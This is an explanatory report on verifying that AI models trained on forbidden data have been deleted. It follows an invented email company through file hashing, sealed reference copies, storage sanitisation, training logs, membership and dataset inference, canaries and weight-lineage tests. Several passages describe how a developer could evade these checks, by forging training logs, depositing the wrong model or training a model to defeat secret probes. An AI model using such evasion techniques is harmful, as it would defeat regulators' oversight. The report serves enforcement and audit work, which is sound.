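The fourth job is to compute a hash of every file on the list before anyone erases anything, and to send the signed list to the FTC. Anyone who later finds a suspicious file can compare its hash with the list in seconds. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash, so it helps to also hash the weight values themselves in a fixed order.

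### What the order covers, and what could test it

Calder should list the copies and descendants before arguing about which ones the order covers, because a lawyer who decides early that the order excludes a model may also stop the search for its copies. The table applies the wording of the Everalbum order to the seven models. The tests in the third column look for traces of the training data, compare weights, or compare outputs.

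| Model | Does Everalbum's wording cover it? | Test that fits | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Hash match | The file's hash |
| Support version | Yes, since the emails shaped the weights it started from | Comparison of weights, or a fingerprint in the outputs | The original's weights, or its recorded outputs |
| Phone copy | Yes, for the same reason | The same | The same |
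| Merge | Yes, through both parents | Comparison of weights with each parent | Both parents' weights |
| Student | Unclear, since the emails influenced it only through the original's answers | Watermark detection, or comparison of outputs | The watermark key, or the original's recorded outputs |
| Insurer's copy | Yes as a model, but it is unclear whether Calder must destroy a file that another company holds | Hash match, or queries if the insurer refuses access to the file | The file's hash, or the original's recorded outputs |
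| Replacement | Only if Calder's account is false and some of the emails went in | Membership inference, dataset inference, or a check of the training log | The emails, similar emails that Calder never used, and the log |

The student is the hard case in law as well as in engineering. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, propose a rule for a similar problem. If a court finds that a model's training infringed copyright, courts would presume that any model "principally derived" from it is tainted too. They would consider how much of the later model's training data came from the earlier one's outputs, and whether the later model got its starting weights or a core ability from the earlier one. Calder's student would clearly qualify, because all of its training data came from the original. A model with only one training document in a thousand written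 by the original probably would not, though a strict reading of "in part" might cover it.

Their rule would also shift the burden of proof to the developer, who could defeat the presumption by proving that the model has an independent and lawful lineage, or by curing the model, for example through unlearning that others can verify. Mukherjee and Chang justify this by arguing that the developer holds the records of where a model came from and can easily produce them. They acknowledge law professor Mark Lemley's warning that a rigid rule of this kind could penalise valuable products that infringe nothing. A proposal about copyright does not bind the FTC, but the agency could write the same presumption into a future order in one sentence.

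### Keeping something to compare against

Thorough deletion makes later checking harder, because six of the seven tests in the table need something from the models Calder must destroy. The seventh needs the emails.

Some tests need more than the final weights. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a trusted authority decides whether a suspect model is a fine-tuned version of another. The claimant gives the authority the parent model, a set of probe inputs and the parent's initial weights (the values its training started from). The authority gets the suspect's weights through a legal complaint. Many companies would not think to keep the initial weights, and if Calder doesn't, nobody can run this test on its models as designed.

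Calder could lawfully keep a reference under the order's exception for material that a government agency asks a company to retain. The FTC would have to ask before the first deadline, 31 March, when Calder would have to destroy the emails of users who had closed their accounts.

The FTC could ask for any of several things, and they differ in what they allow and what they put at risk.

A sealed copy of the weights allows every comparison in the table, as well as tests not yet invented, but it also means the forbidden model still exists. Anyone who stole the copy would have everything the order was meant to remove, and could try prompting it to reproduce passages of the emails. A third party should therefore hold the copy in encrypted form on a machine with no network connection, with the key split between the custodian and the FTC so that neither can open it alone.

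Keeping the old version creates another risk if Calder alters the original by unlearning instead of replacing it. According to Gulati and Wunder, someone who compares a model before and after unlearning may be able to tell which records the company targeted, even when the new version alone no longer reveals them. For Calder, that would identify the people whose emails it had misused. The old version should therefore stay under seal even after a test has cleared the new one.

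Keeping only hashes avoids these dangers, because nobody can rebuild a 14-gigabyte file from a short code. Hashes would identify the insurer's copy, a forgotten backup or the file on the engineer's laptop, but they would not match any file that someone altered after Calder made its list.

Storing the models' outputs is a middle option. Before the erasure, the FTC could ask the original and the support version a few thousand questions and record the answers, along with the probabilities the models gave to each word. It could also obtain the keys to any watermark. The FTC could then use these to test the student and suspect models that it can only query. It could not use them to compare weights, and later investigators would be limited to the questions asked before the erasure. The FTC should keep the questions secret, or Calder could train a surviving model to answer them differently. Before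 storing the answers, it should also check them for passages from the emails.

Testing the replacement requires keeping a sample of the forbidden emails, private messages that the order was meant to destroy. A few thousand would usually be enough for a test that pools many records, and the custodian could hold them under the same terms as the weights. Hashes would be safer to keep, but they wouldn't work for a test that measures a model's response to the emails' text.

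Whoever takes the reference must also make sure it is genuine. Shang and colleagues worry about a claimant who submits a forged parent model to win credit for someone else's work. In one of their scenarios, the platforms that host models hold the evidence so that the claimant can't alter it. In a deletion case, Calder would gain by depositing the wrong model, because its surviving copies would then look unrelated to the deposit. The custodian should copy the files directly from the servers that run the product, ask the copy and the live service the same questions, and check that the answers agree.

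For a model like Calder's, keeping a sealed copy for a fixed term of perhaps five years is worth the risk. The support version and the merge are the most likely to survive, and hashes would miss both as soon as anyone trained them further. For a model that readily reproduces private data, it is better to keep hashes and screened outputs, even though some descendants may then go undetected. Someone has to manage either arrangement. *The Law of Stop* (2026) observes that an agency can develop the ability to verify compliance through continuing supervision, while a court that issues a single deletion order may lack the access or expertise.

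### Erasing the files

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's guidance on erasing storage. The current edition replaced a 2014 version on 26 September 2025. It defines sanitisation as a process that makes access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". A draft published two months earlier describes three methods. Clearing a device overwrites or resets everything a user can reach through its normal interface. Purging it makes recovery infeasible even for a well-equipped laboratory, but leaves the device potentially usable. Destroying it, for instance by melting or burning, prevents both recovery and reuse.

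The right way to erase a file depends on where it is stored. Overwriting may fail on the engineer's laptop, because a flash drive can have more physical storage than its user can address. The draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the user can reach 900. The other 124 gigabytes could hold eight copies of Calder's original. The drive's built-in sanitise command can reach that space if the manufacturer implemented it properly. The final edition gives advice on trusting manufacturers' implementations, and for most techniques it refers readers to an engineering standard, IEEE 2883.

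Calder can't reach the physical drives that hold its cloud files, and according to the draft, cryptographic erase may be the only viable option for such storage. This method takes a fraction of a second and destroys the key to encrypted data, leaving the scrambled data in place. But if Calder saved the weights before it turned encryption on, an unencrypted version may remain on the drive. If a backup or an escrow service still holds the key, someone could use it to recover the model. Calder also stores its customers' lawful emails in the same cloud account, so it can erase the models without erasing the emails only if the models have their own key.

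The draft distinguishes verification from validation. Verification establishes that the technique finished without errors, for example by reading the tool's status report. Validation is the decision that the technique was good enough for this data and this device. Using a magnet on a flash drive could pass verification but should fail validation. Under the draft, sampling a device's contents afterwards is unnecessary unless the organisation requires it. An enforcer should require it, because the draft was written for organisations protecting their own secrets, and a company under a deletion order may have a reason to keep the file.

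A certificate under the draft records the device's serial number, the method, the tool and its version, how someone verified the result, and that person's name, position and signature. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *MP-6(1) Media Sanitization* describes a related control for computer systems that also records the files that were on the device and the people who approved the erasure. Such certificates would give the FTC far more information than Everalbum's one-sentence confirmation.

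It would still cover only the devices on Calder's list. The draft assumes that an organisation knows where its information is, and leaves finding it to other guidance. It adds that where tracking breaks down, records "will only show that specific media was sanitized". If Calder has certificates for 40 drives, they don't show whether a 41st exists or has been sanitized.

Cryptographers have stronger methods for a single device, which don't require trusting the device's own report. In a proof of secure erasure, a verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then asks it to calculate something from that data. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns the right answer in time has had no room for its old contents. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes using such proofs on small connected devices, which may change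 owners.

The device could cheat by passing the calculation to another machine, so most of these protocols assume that it is cut off from outside help. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) prove three protocols secure under the weaker assumption that the device's link to any helper is relatively slow. That assumption might suit a security camera with a built-in model, but it suits a cloud server badly because data centres connect their machines with fast links. Even a perfect proof shows only that this device erased its memory during the protocol, and someone could have copied the model beforehand.

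### Recording how the replacement was trained

Calder still has to support its claim that the replacement never learned from the emails. The obvious evidence is a training log, which records the order of the data and saves the weights at intervals. A verifier can start from one saved set of weights, repeat the recorded steps on the recorded data, and check that the result is close to the next saved set. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) demonstrates that a company can forge such a log. Calder's log is therefore stronger evidence if an outsider received it piece by piece during training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes a similar approach and has the trainer commit to the data in advance.

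Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol by which a trainer convinces a verifier of the data behind a set of weights. One of their methods relies on the fact that a model fits data unusually well for a short time after training on it. If a batch is logged as coming just before a checkpoint, the checkpoint should do noticeably better on that batch. This can expose a trainer who claims to have used data it did not. Calder's critics would instead suspect that it used emails missing from the log, but Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the method could not reliably detect added data.

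Another approach is a cryptographic proof that the whole training run happened as described, without revealing the data or the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a two-stage version called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for proven answers to questions about both. The difficulty is the amount of computation, since training takes vastly more than answering a query. Liu and Sharma cite one system that needs a little under a second for each training step of a model with 10 million weights, and Calder's model is 700 times larger.

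Liu and Sharma made their own system faster by allowing a small chance of missing a cheat. At every training step, it records a hash of the data and short codes computed from the weights before and after the step. It signs each entry and links it to the one before, so nobody can change an entry later without breaking the chain. It also reruns a random 1% of the steps to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change in the weights. They tested it on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the largest, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

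Someone with the final weights and the record can look up whether a particular text was used in training. For Calder, this is close to what the FTC needs to know, provided somebody has kept the emails or their hashes in the right form. An exact lookup would miss any email that Calder reworded before training.

The spot checks are more likely to catch large violations than small ones. Suppose Calder secretly used the emails and falsified the entries for the steps that contained them. The chance that the spot checks alone would catch at least one of k false entries is 1 − 0.99^k, which is over 99% for 500 false entries but less than 10% for ten. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection for amounts of data large enough to poison a model, meaning to change its behaviour on purpose. But the wording of the Everalbum order covers a model even if only ten emails went into it.

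The system also depends on a hidden program that the trainer must not be able to alter or imitate, which Liu and Sharma treat as an engineering assumption. The software has to be running during training, so it can't provide evidence about the original or the student. The FTC could require it for the replacement if it asked before April. But a record of one training run is not evidence about another. If Calder trained a second model on the emails without recording it, an investigator would have to find that model and test it directly.

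## Finding the models trained on the forbidden data

Calder, the invented email company, says its replacement model never learned from the 500,000 forbidden emails. If the training log is missing, or nobody trusts it, an investigator has to look for traces of the emails in the model itself. She can run the same tests on any other model she finds, including one that shares no weights with the deleted model.

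Membership inference tests whether one record was in a model's training data. Dataset inference tests whether a developer used a set of records, by pooling weak signals from many of them. Membership inference misses most records in large models, but dataset inference can give a clear result from a few dozen if the investigator has suitable records to compare them with. Finding those comparison records is usually the hard part.

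### Testing one email

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the training text more probable. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The investigator runs an email through the model and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so text that the model predicts well has a low loss. For four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, the loss is 2.3.

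A model's low loss on an email doesn't show that it trained on that email, because any model has a low loss on "Thanks, see you on Monday". *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) compared documents that a model had trained on with unused documents of similar difficulty. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no test that relied on the suspect model alone detected more than 1.6% of the training documents, compared with 1% for random guessing.

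The investigator therefore needs to compare the suspect with a similar model that did not train on the email. If the email's loss is 2.33 in the comparison model and 2.30 in the suspect, the suspect's gain is the difference, 0.03. Taking the difference removes most of the effect of how predictable the email is.

Then she sets a threshold. For a false-positive rate of 1%, she flags only emails with a higher gain than 99% of similar emails that she knows the suspect did not train on.

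The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, is a version that takes more computation, because the tester trains many comparison models, some with the record and some without it, and works out which group the suspect model's loss on that record fits better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion weights to test how well this could work. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random unused one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the models saw their training data once, as is common for large models, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Even among the 1,000 records with the highest scores for one model, 287 had not been in its training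 set.

Banaei and colleagues gave the test a better comparison model than any real investigator is likely to have. They repeated the last stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. They made 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. The comparison model came from the institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions.

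The table gives their results for documents that the model had not seen before the last stage. It also includes a fine-tuning result from *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026). The paper's test checks whether the right token still had an unusually high probability where the model guessed wrong.

| Study | What the model trained on | Detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
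|---|---|---|
| Banaei and colleagues | A document seen once, with one threshold for all types of text | 3.8% |
| The same | The same, after dividing each gain by its estimated random error | 8.8% |
| The same | A document seen once, with a separate threshold for each type of text | 16.5% |
| The same | A post from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, seen once, with its own threshold | 52.0% |
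| The same | A research paper seen eight times | 79% |
| Ilić and colleagues | Wikipedia text used to fine-tune GPT-2, an older and smaller model | 66.3% |

The 79% comes from only about 100 pairs, so the highest-scoring unused paper set the threshold. Still, repetition clearly helps, so Calder's investigator should start with emails that many users received, such as newsletters and long forwarded chains. Many emails, like many StackExchange posts, are short and formulaic, so they may be easier to detect than the 3.8% suggests, although the study included no emails.

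If only 0.2% of the documents she screens were in the training data, a detection rate of 3.8% means fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

Later training removed little of the evidence. After Banaei and colleagues put both models through the institute's full process for turning the raw model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained. The form of the text mattered more. The effect was about a third as large when the model had trained on the source code of a paper and the test used text taken from the PDF. The investigator should therefore ask Calder for the program that cleaned the emails before training and run it on her own copies.

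If the investigator runs these tests through Calder's own service, she gives the emails back to the company that had to delete them. Having a custodian run the tests on a copy of the model is safer.

### Pooling many emails

In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the inserted document had a higher gain than its unused partner in 85.4% of pairs. The average difference was 0.0221, about 0.71 times the standard deviation of 0.0309, so chance can easily hide a difference of that size in a single pair.

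Averaging over n pairs leaves the expected difference the same but divides the random variation by the square root of n. The test therefore needs ((1.64 + 0.84) / 0.71)² pairs, which rounds up to 13, where 1.64 is the value for a 5% false-positive rate and 0.84 is the value for an 80% detection rate. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% raises the number of pairs to 20. To check the figure of 13, Banaei and colleagues drew random sets of 13 pairs from their data, and the test detected the training documents in 81% of the draws.

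Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) introduced pooling in *Dataset Inference* as a way to catch stolen image classifiers. A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each label, and training tends to push the boundaries away from the training images. To estimate an image's distance from a boundary, the researchers added noise in a random direction and counted the steps until the label changed. They repeated this in several directions and turned the distances into one score per image. They then compared the scores of the owner's training images with those of unseen images using a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

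They also explained why this works by analyzing a simplified classifier trained on 50,000 records. Someone judging whether a single record was in the training data would be right 52.6% of the time, but someone pooling all the records would almost never be wrong. In their experiments, the test needed fewer than 50 private images to detect most kinds of theft with a false-positive rate of 1%. It did not flag a control model trained on separate data.

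That control may have been too easy. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) reports false positives for independent models trained on different data from the same distribution. Calder's replacement would be such a model if it was trained on emails from users who had consented. A thief could also evade the test by training the stolen model to resist small changes to its input, which lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points.

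Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, adapted the method to language models. For Calder, it would work like this:

1. The investigator collects the forbidden emails and a set of similar emails that Calder cannot have used, and splits each set in half.
2. On the first halves, she calculates 52 membership scores for each email. Some use the loss alone, some compare it with other models, and some measure how the loss changes when she adds typing errors. She fits a formula that gives most weight to the scores that best separate the two sets.
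3. She applies the formula to the second halves, which played no part in fitting it, and uses a t-test to compare the averages.

The researchers tried this on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public. With 1,000 texts from each source and a p-value below 0.1 as the cut-off, the test detected the training data from all 20 sources. It gave no false alarms in 20 comparisons where both sides were text the model had not been trained on, but that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 14%.

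The same study shows that a test can score well for the wrong reason when the two sets come from different sources. An existing test had scored an AUC of about 0.7 at telling Wikipedia articles in Pythia's training data from articles written later. The researchers replaced the older articles with others of the same age that Pythia had never trained on, and the AUC was still 0.7, so the test had been detecting the articles' age.

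Collecting more records does not solve this problem. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 research papers that their model had never trained on with unused StackExchange posts, and the pooled test wrongly flagged the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. The model had trained on many other research papers, which made it better at predicting research papers in general. This improvement on unseen papers, 0.042, was larger than the extra effect of training on a particular paper, 0.023. A replacement model trained on lawful emails will likewise be better at predicting every email, so Calder's investigator needs unused emails from the same service and period for comparison.

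She may not be able to get new samples. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that the source of a dataset may no longer exist. This is a serious obstacle because most of the companies under FTC orders had closed or become insolvent. A comparison set is much easier to collect while the service is still running, which is another reason to collect it before the first deletion deadline.

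Pooling also works badly when a company used only part of the forbidden data, even though the order would still cover the model. Suppose Calder used one email in ten and the investigator doesn't know which ones. The average difference falls to a tenth of its size, so she needs about a hundred times as many pairs, or roughly 1,200. If Calder used one in a hundred, she needs roughly 120,000 pairs to find an average difference of about 0.0002, and even a tiny mismatch between the two sets could hide that difference or be mistaken for it.

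### The case against membership tests as proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these tests would not be sound evidence against the developer of a large commercial model. To persuade a judge, the accuser has to show that the test would flag only a small share of models trained without the data. An outsider can't measure this false-positive rate, because she doesn't know what else was in the training set and can't afford to train such models.

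Testing other unused records on the same model does not measure how often the test would wrongly flag the record in question. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain email would still have a very low loss on it, through chance in training, but a high loss on every other unused email. An investigator who treats a very low loss as a sign of training will find no false positives on the other emails, although the false positive rate for this email is 50%.

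Zhang and colleagues reject three common substitutes for the missing models:

- Records newer than the model differ from older ones in topic and style.
- Records from just before and just after the end of data collection are more alike, but the developer may have collected that source months earlier, so the test could miss data the model did use.
- Unpublished drafts, which Maini, Jia and colleagues suggested as a comparison set for authors, fail because publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Suppose that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on her books would still find "Harry Potter" more probable, because it learned the name from reviews and fan sites.

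The objection about publication has less force for the kind of data the FTC deals with, because people don't publish reviews of private emails or bedroom camera recordings. But each email exists in at least two mailboxes. If an Ever-style order covered a user who refused consent and her colleague had given it, the company may have lawfully trained on the colleague's copy. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes the general problem that text outside the training data can overlap heavily with text in it. Calder's investigator should remove every email that also appears in a consenting user's account before testing.

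Pooling also weakens the example of the unlucky model, because a quirk that affects one email barely changes the average of 500. Two of the Allen Institute's training runs, which used the same data in a different order, differed by only 0.0001 on average on text that neither had seen. Unsuitable comparison records are still a problem, and the false alarms over research papers show how badly they can make a test fail.

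### Canaries, watermarks and extracted text

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence because each allows a bound on the false-positive rate without training any new models.

A canary is a unique, random record placed in data so that traces of it in a model are evidence that the model trained on that data. For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article. An investigator could later calculate the model's loss on the inserted number and on other possible numbers, then rank them from lowest loss to highest. Because the number was chosen at random, if the model never trained on it, the probability that it has one of the k lowest losses among N possible numbers is at most k/N, whatever else the model trained on.

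Someone has to plant a canary before the company collects the data, and the FTC usually arrives years later. But emails already contain many random strings that can serve the same purpose, such as booking references and password-reset codes. An investigator could take 1,000 of these codes from the forbidden emails and rank each one among 1,000 random alternatives in the same format by the probability the replacement model assigns to it. If the model never trained on the emails, about ten real codes should rank in the top 1%. The probability of 40 or more doing so by chance is less than one in a billion.

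This would be the soundest test available for Calder if the codes are random and appear nowhere in the lawful data. But a code that a model saw only once may leave no measurable trace, so a negative result would be weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the forbidden data.

A watermark is a secret statistical pattern in text. In the version Zhang and colleagues describe, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the writer's software slightly favours green ones. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the preference, and tests can detect it even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. Calder's users did not watermark their emails, so watermarks can't help identify models trained on the forbidden data. They are better suited to text that a model wrote, such as the answers Calder used to train its student model.

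**Extraction.** If a model prints a long passage of a private email, it almost certainly trained on a copy. This inference holds only if the passage isn't predictable, as a standard legal footer would be, and the prompt doesn't contain it. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as the number of prompts the investigator tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. With ten prompts and a million equally plausible continuations, the rate would be about one in 100,000, and a distinctive 50-token passage has far more than a million plausible alternatives.

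Extraction is the easiest evidence to explain to a judge, but failing to extract anything proves very little. Hayes and colleagues found that, of the 713 training records LiRA had correctly identified among its highest scores, the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model can learn from an email without being likely to reproduce it. This form of extraction can't be used on a face recogniser, because it doesn't produce text or pictures.

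### Compelling the training data or a new training run

Zhang and colleagues assume an accuser who can't see the training data, but an FTC investigator can demand it. If the company hands over the real training set, she can search it for the emails and needs no statistics. She still can't be sure that the set is genuine and complete.

Kong and colleagues forged training logs to leave out a disputed record. At each training step that used the record, the forger tries many other batches of data and logs the one that changes the weights by almost the same amount. Anyone who repeats the logged steps gets nearly the same model. The method produced valid forgeries for at least 98.8% of the records in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small photographs. It failed for records unlike the rest of the data.

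Each of those forgeries hides one record, but Calder would have to hide 500,000. If the rest of its training data were web pages, it would have few emails to substitute for them, and forging a log would probably be much harder, though the experiments did not test this. The investigator can also check the log with a pooled test on the finished model, which does not rely on Calder's records.

The investigator can also use compulsion to get the models that Zhang and colleagues say are missing. It could have 19 new models trained on the data Calder says it used, each with the data in a different random order. If Calder's account is true, its replacement is a twentieth model of the same kind and has a 1 in 20 chance of responding most strongly to the forbidden emails, so the test's actual false-positive rate is 5%. Reaching 1% would take 99 new models.

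Nobody is likely to pay for 99 training runs, but results from OLMo suggest that one could be nearly as informative. When Banaei and colleagues replaced their ideal comparison model with a run that used the same data in a different order, the pooled test needed 14 pairs instead of 13. When they used a saved copy of the model from before the last stage of training, it needed 87.

They also reran only the last stage of training, which covered 50 billion tokens and followed 4 trillion tokens of earlier training. An investigator could save money the same way if she knew that the emails could only have entered at the end. Otherwise she would need a complete run, and Calder's took a month.

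The result depends on whether Calder described the rest of its training data honestly. If Calder secretly trained on other emails too, the suspect model would predict emails in general better than the new model, even without having trained on the forbidden ones. She would still need unused emails as a control.

She should also ask how Calder picked the 500,000 emails. If it drew them at random from a larger store, the emails left behind are an ideal comparison set, because only chance separates the two groups. Any consistent difference in how the replacement responds to the two groups would mean that the chosen emails had influenced it, perhaps indirectly, since a replacement trained on the old model's answers could show the same difference.

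### Photographs and faces

The Everalbum, Ring and Rite Aid orders all concerned photos or videos, so results for language models are only a rough guide. The strongest recent work on images deals with models that generate them. In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) estimate what share of a collection a developer used, without needing a comparison set of real unused pictures. They have a different type of image generator redraw each picture and treat the new versions as unused. Redrawing leaves slight artefacts, so they pass the originals through part of the same software to give them similar artefacts. Then they compare the membership scores of the two sets.

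On a generator with 1.5 billion weights, their estimates were wrong by about six percentage points on average. Checking 1,000 images took 42.5 minutes on one processor, while an earlier method would have needed more than 1,500 hours. Such an estimate could help a court that weighs how much forbidden data a company used, as Wilf-Townsend proposes. But the researchers left out the case in which the developer used none of the collection, which is what a company claims after a deletion. An estimate of 5% might mean that the company used fifty photos in a thousand, or none.

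*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a hypothetical court case in which a company fights a membership test. An auditor gives the judge a list of images that she says the company trained on, and shows that her test rarely flags ordinary unused images. Without needing to know anything about her test, the company then looks for unused images that closely resemble the ones on her list. The judge runs the test on these look-alikes and dismisses the case if it flags many of them.

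They tried this on small image classifiers, using look-alikes that were real photos from a public collection. In one experiment, a test that wrongly flagged 0.003% of ordinary unused photos flagged roughly 5% of the look-alikes, about 1,800 times as many. For other combinations of classifier and modern test, the increase ranged from 3 to nearly 400 times. They also got high rates with images altered so that the classifier would process them like the flagged ones, but a judge could reasonably give those less weight.

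The classifiers had memorised a great deal of their training data, which may exaggerate the effect. The one in the first experiment classified about 97% of its training images correctly, but only 58% of new ones. The objection is still fair. Rezaei and Liu compare it with DNA evidence, where experts calculate the chance of a coincidental match within the relevant population. An auditor who tests photos of people from one ethnic group should measure her false positives on photos of other people from that group.

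Look-alike photos make it much harder to show that a model was trained on one particular photo than to show that it was trained on a collection. The FTC doesn't have to prove which of a user's photos went into a model, because any of them would bring the model under the order. Rezaei and Liu suggest that in face recognition the tests may be better at detecting whether a person's photos were used than whether a particular picture was, though they leave that to further research.

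A face recogniser learns to give similar embeddings to photos of the same person. An investigator could therefore measure how closely a model groups the photos of each former user, and compare the results with those for people who never used the app. She would have to match the two groups for age, ethnicity and picture quality, and exclude anyone whose face appears in the public datasets that a company like Everalbum also trained on.

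If a person-level test works, the investigator would not need the original pictures, some of which Everalbum had to destroy before it had to destroy the models. Former users could volunteer new photos of themselves instead.

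## Finding models built from the deleted model's weights

Suppose that, a year after the deletion, the insurance company that licensed Calder's original launches an assistant that answers customers' questions about claims. The insurer says it trained the assistant from scratch, but the investigator suspects that the insurer fine-tuned its old copy of the original instead.

She could test the assistant for traces of the forbidden emails, but she may not have to. Calder has admitted that the original learned from the emails, so proving that the assistant descends from the original would also prove that the emails helped shape it. She can test for descent without the private messages, but she needs something from the deleted model, such as a sealed copy of the weights, a set of recorded answers, or a list showing the order of its training data.

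The investigator's null hypothesis is that the deleted model and the suspect assistant are independent, meaning that each was trained from its own random weights. How well she can test this depends on whether she can inspect the assistant's weights, see the probability it gives to each token, or only read its answers. A fingerprint is a feature that identifies a model and its descendants. A developer can plant one, but most tests rely on features that ordinary training leaves in the model.

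### Comparing the weights

Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only a little, so an investigator who has the assistant's weights and the sealed copy can start by comparing them number by number. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) does this with the cosine, which is 1 for two sets of weights that are proportional to each other and close to 0 for unrelated sets. A copy of the open model Mistral 7B, rounded to 4 bits, scored 0.998 against the version it came from and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The program reads only a sample of the weights, 100 to 300 megabytes for a 7-billion-weight model, and takes about two minutes, so an agency could screen hundreds of public models in a day.

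A gap that wide is clear without a statistical test. But heavy further training can make two related models much less alike, so the investigator has to know how similar two independent models could be by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate this without training any new models.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which combine signals from the layer before. Their numbering is arbitrary. If an engineer swaps unit 5 with unit 9, along with all their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. No position is special at the start of training, because the starting weights are random, and the usual training methods treat all positions alike. A renumbered version of the original was therefore just as likely to come out of Calder's training run as the real one. Statisticians call such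 versions exchangeable copies. For the assistant, the test works like this:

1. The investigator measures the distance between the assistant's weights and the original's.
2. She renumbers the original's hidden units at random and measures the distance again. She does this 99 times, with a new numbering each time.
3. She ranks all 100 distances.

If the two models are independent, the real numbering is no more likely to fit best than any other, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the smallest distance. If the assistant descends from the original, its unit 5 still resembles the original's unit 5, so the real numbering should fit best, which gives a p-value of 0.01. The 1% false-positive rate is exact, whatever data either model trained on. The proof requires no assumptions about how the insurer trained the assistant, so the investigator needs to know only how Calder trained the original.

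With 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues devised a quicker version. It pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks how closely the paired units' numbers agree. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle, so a formula gives a p-value for each layer, and the researchers combine these into one result.

Researchers tried the tests on 21 open models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 share an ancestor, and all 69 had tiny p-values. For these pairs, the quicker version of the tests typically gave p-values too small for a computer to store as an ordinary number. The tests also linked Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2.

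To check whether the test would wrongly link unrelated models, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random weights. The quicker version of the test gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.82 at four points in training, so it did not mistake shared data for evidence that one model was built from the other. The runs were short, at 18 billion tokens, but the proof does not depend on their length.

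The exact test fails if someone has renumbered the assistant's units since the fine-tuning, or if its layers differ in size from the original's. Zhu and colleagues have a second test for these cases. In many language models each hidden unit multiplies two signals, and a renumbering that preserves the model's answers should have to move both together. The second test matches the two models' units by the first signal, matches them again by the second, and checks whether the results agree. Nobody has proved that its scores are true p-values, but on the 141 independent pairs of models they spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should, and for every related pair the score was almost zero.

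Neither test shows which of two models came first, or whether both were built from a third. This doesn't matter in Calder's case, because Calder trained the original from scratch and the assistant appeared later. But many companies start from a public model. If Calder had fine-tuned Llama on the emails, the tests would link the deleted model to every other company's version of Llama.

The investigator could then subtract Llama's weights from both models and compare only the changes. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the changes from separate fine-tuning runs are nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity close to 0, so a high similarity would suggest that the suspect model contains the deleted model's fine-tuning. They also warn that the changes can look alike when two models were trained on overlapping data, so she would need to run the same comparison on fine-tuned versions of Llama that she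 knows were not built from the deleted model.

A student that learned only from the original's answers counts as independent in all these tests, because it started from its own random weights.

### Using the order of the training data

If the investigator can query the assistant but can't inspect its weights, the best evidence may be the order in which the original saw its training data. A language model tends to remember recent training text better than earlier text. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that this leaves a faint record of the order, which usually survives fine-tuning. (A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has erased and written over.)

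The investigator takes a sample of documents from Calder's training log, runs each one through the assistant, and records how probable the assistant finds it. She ranks the documents twice, by their position in the log and by their probability, and calculates Spearman's rank correlation:

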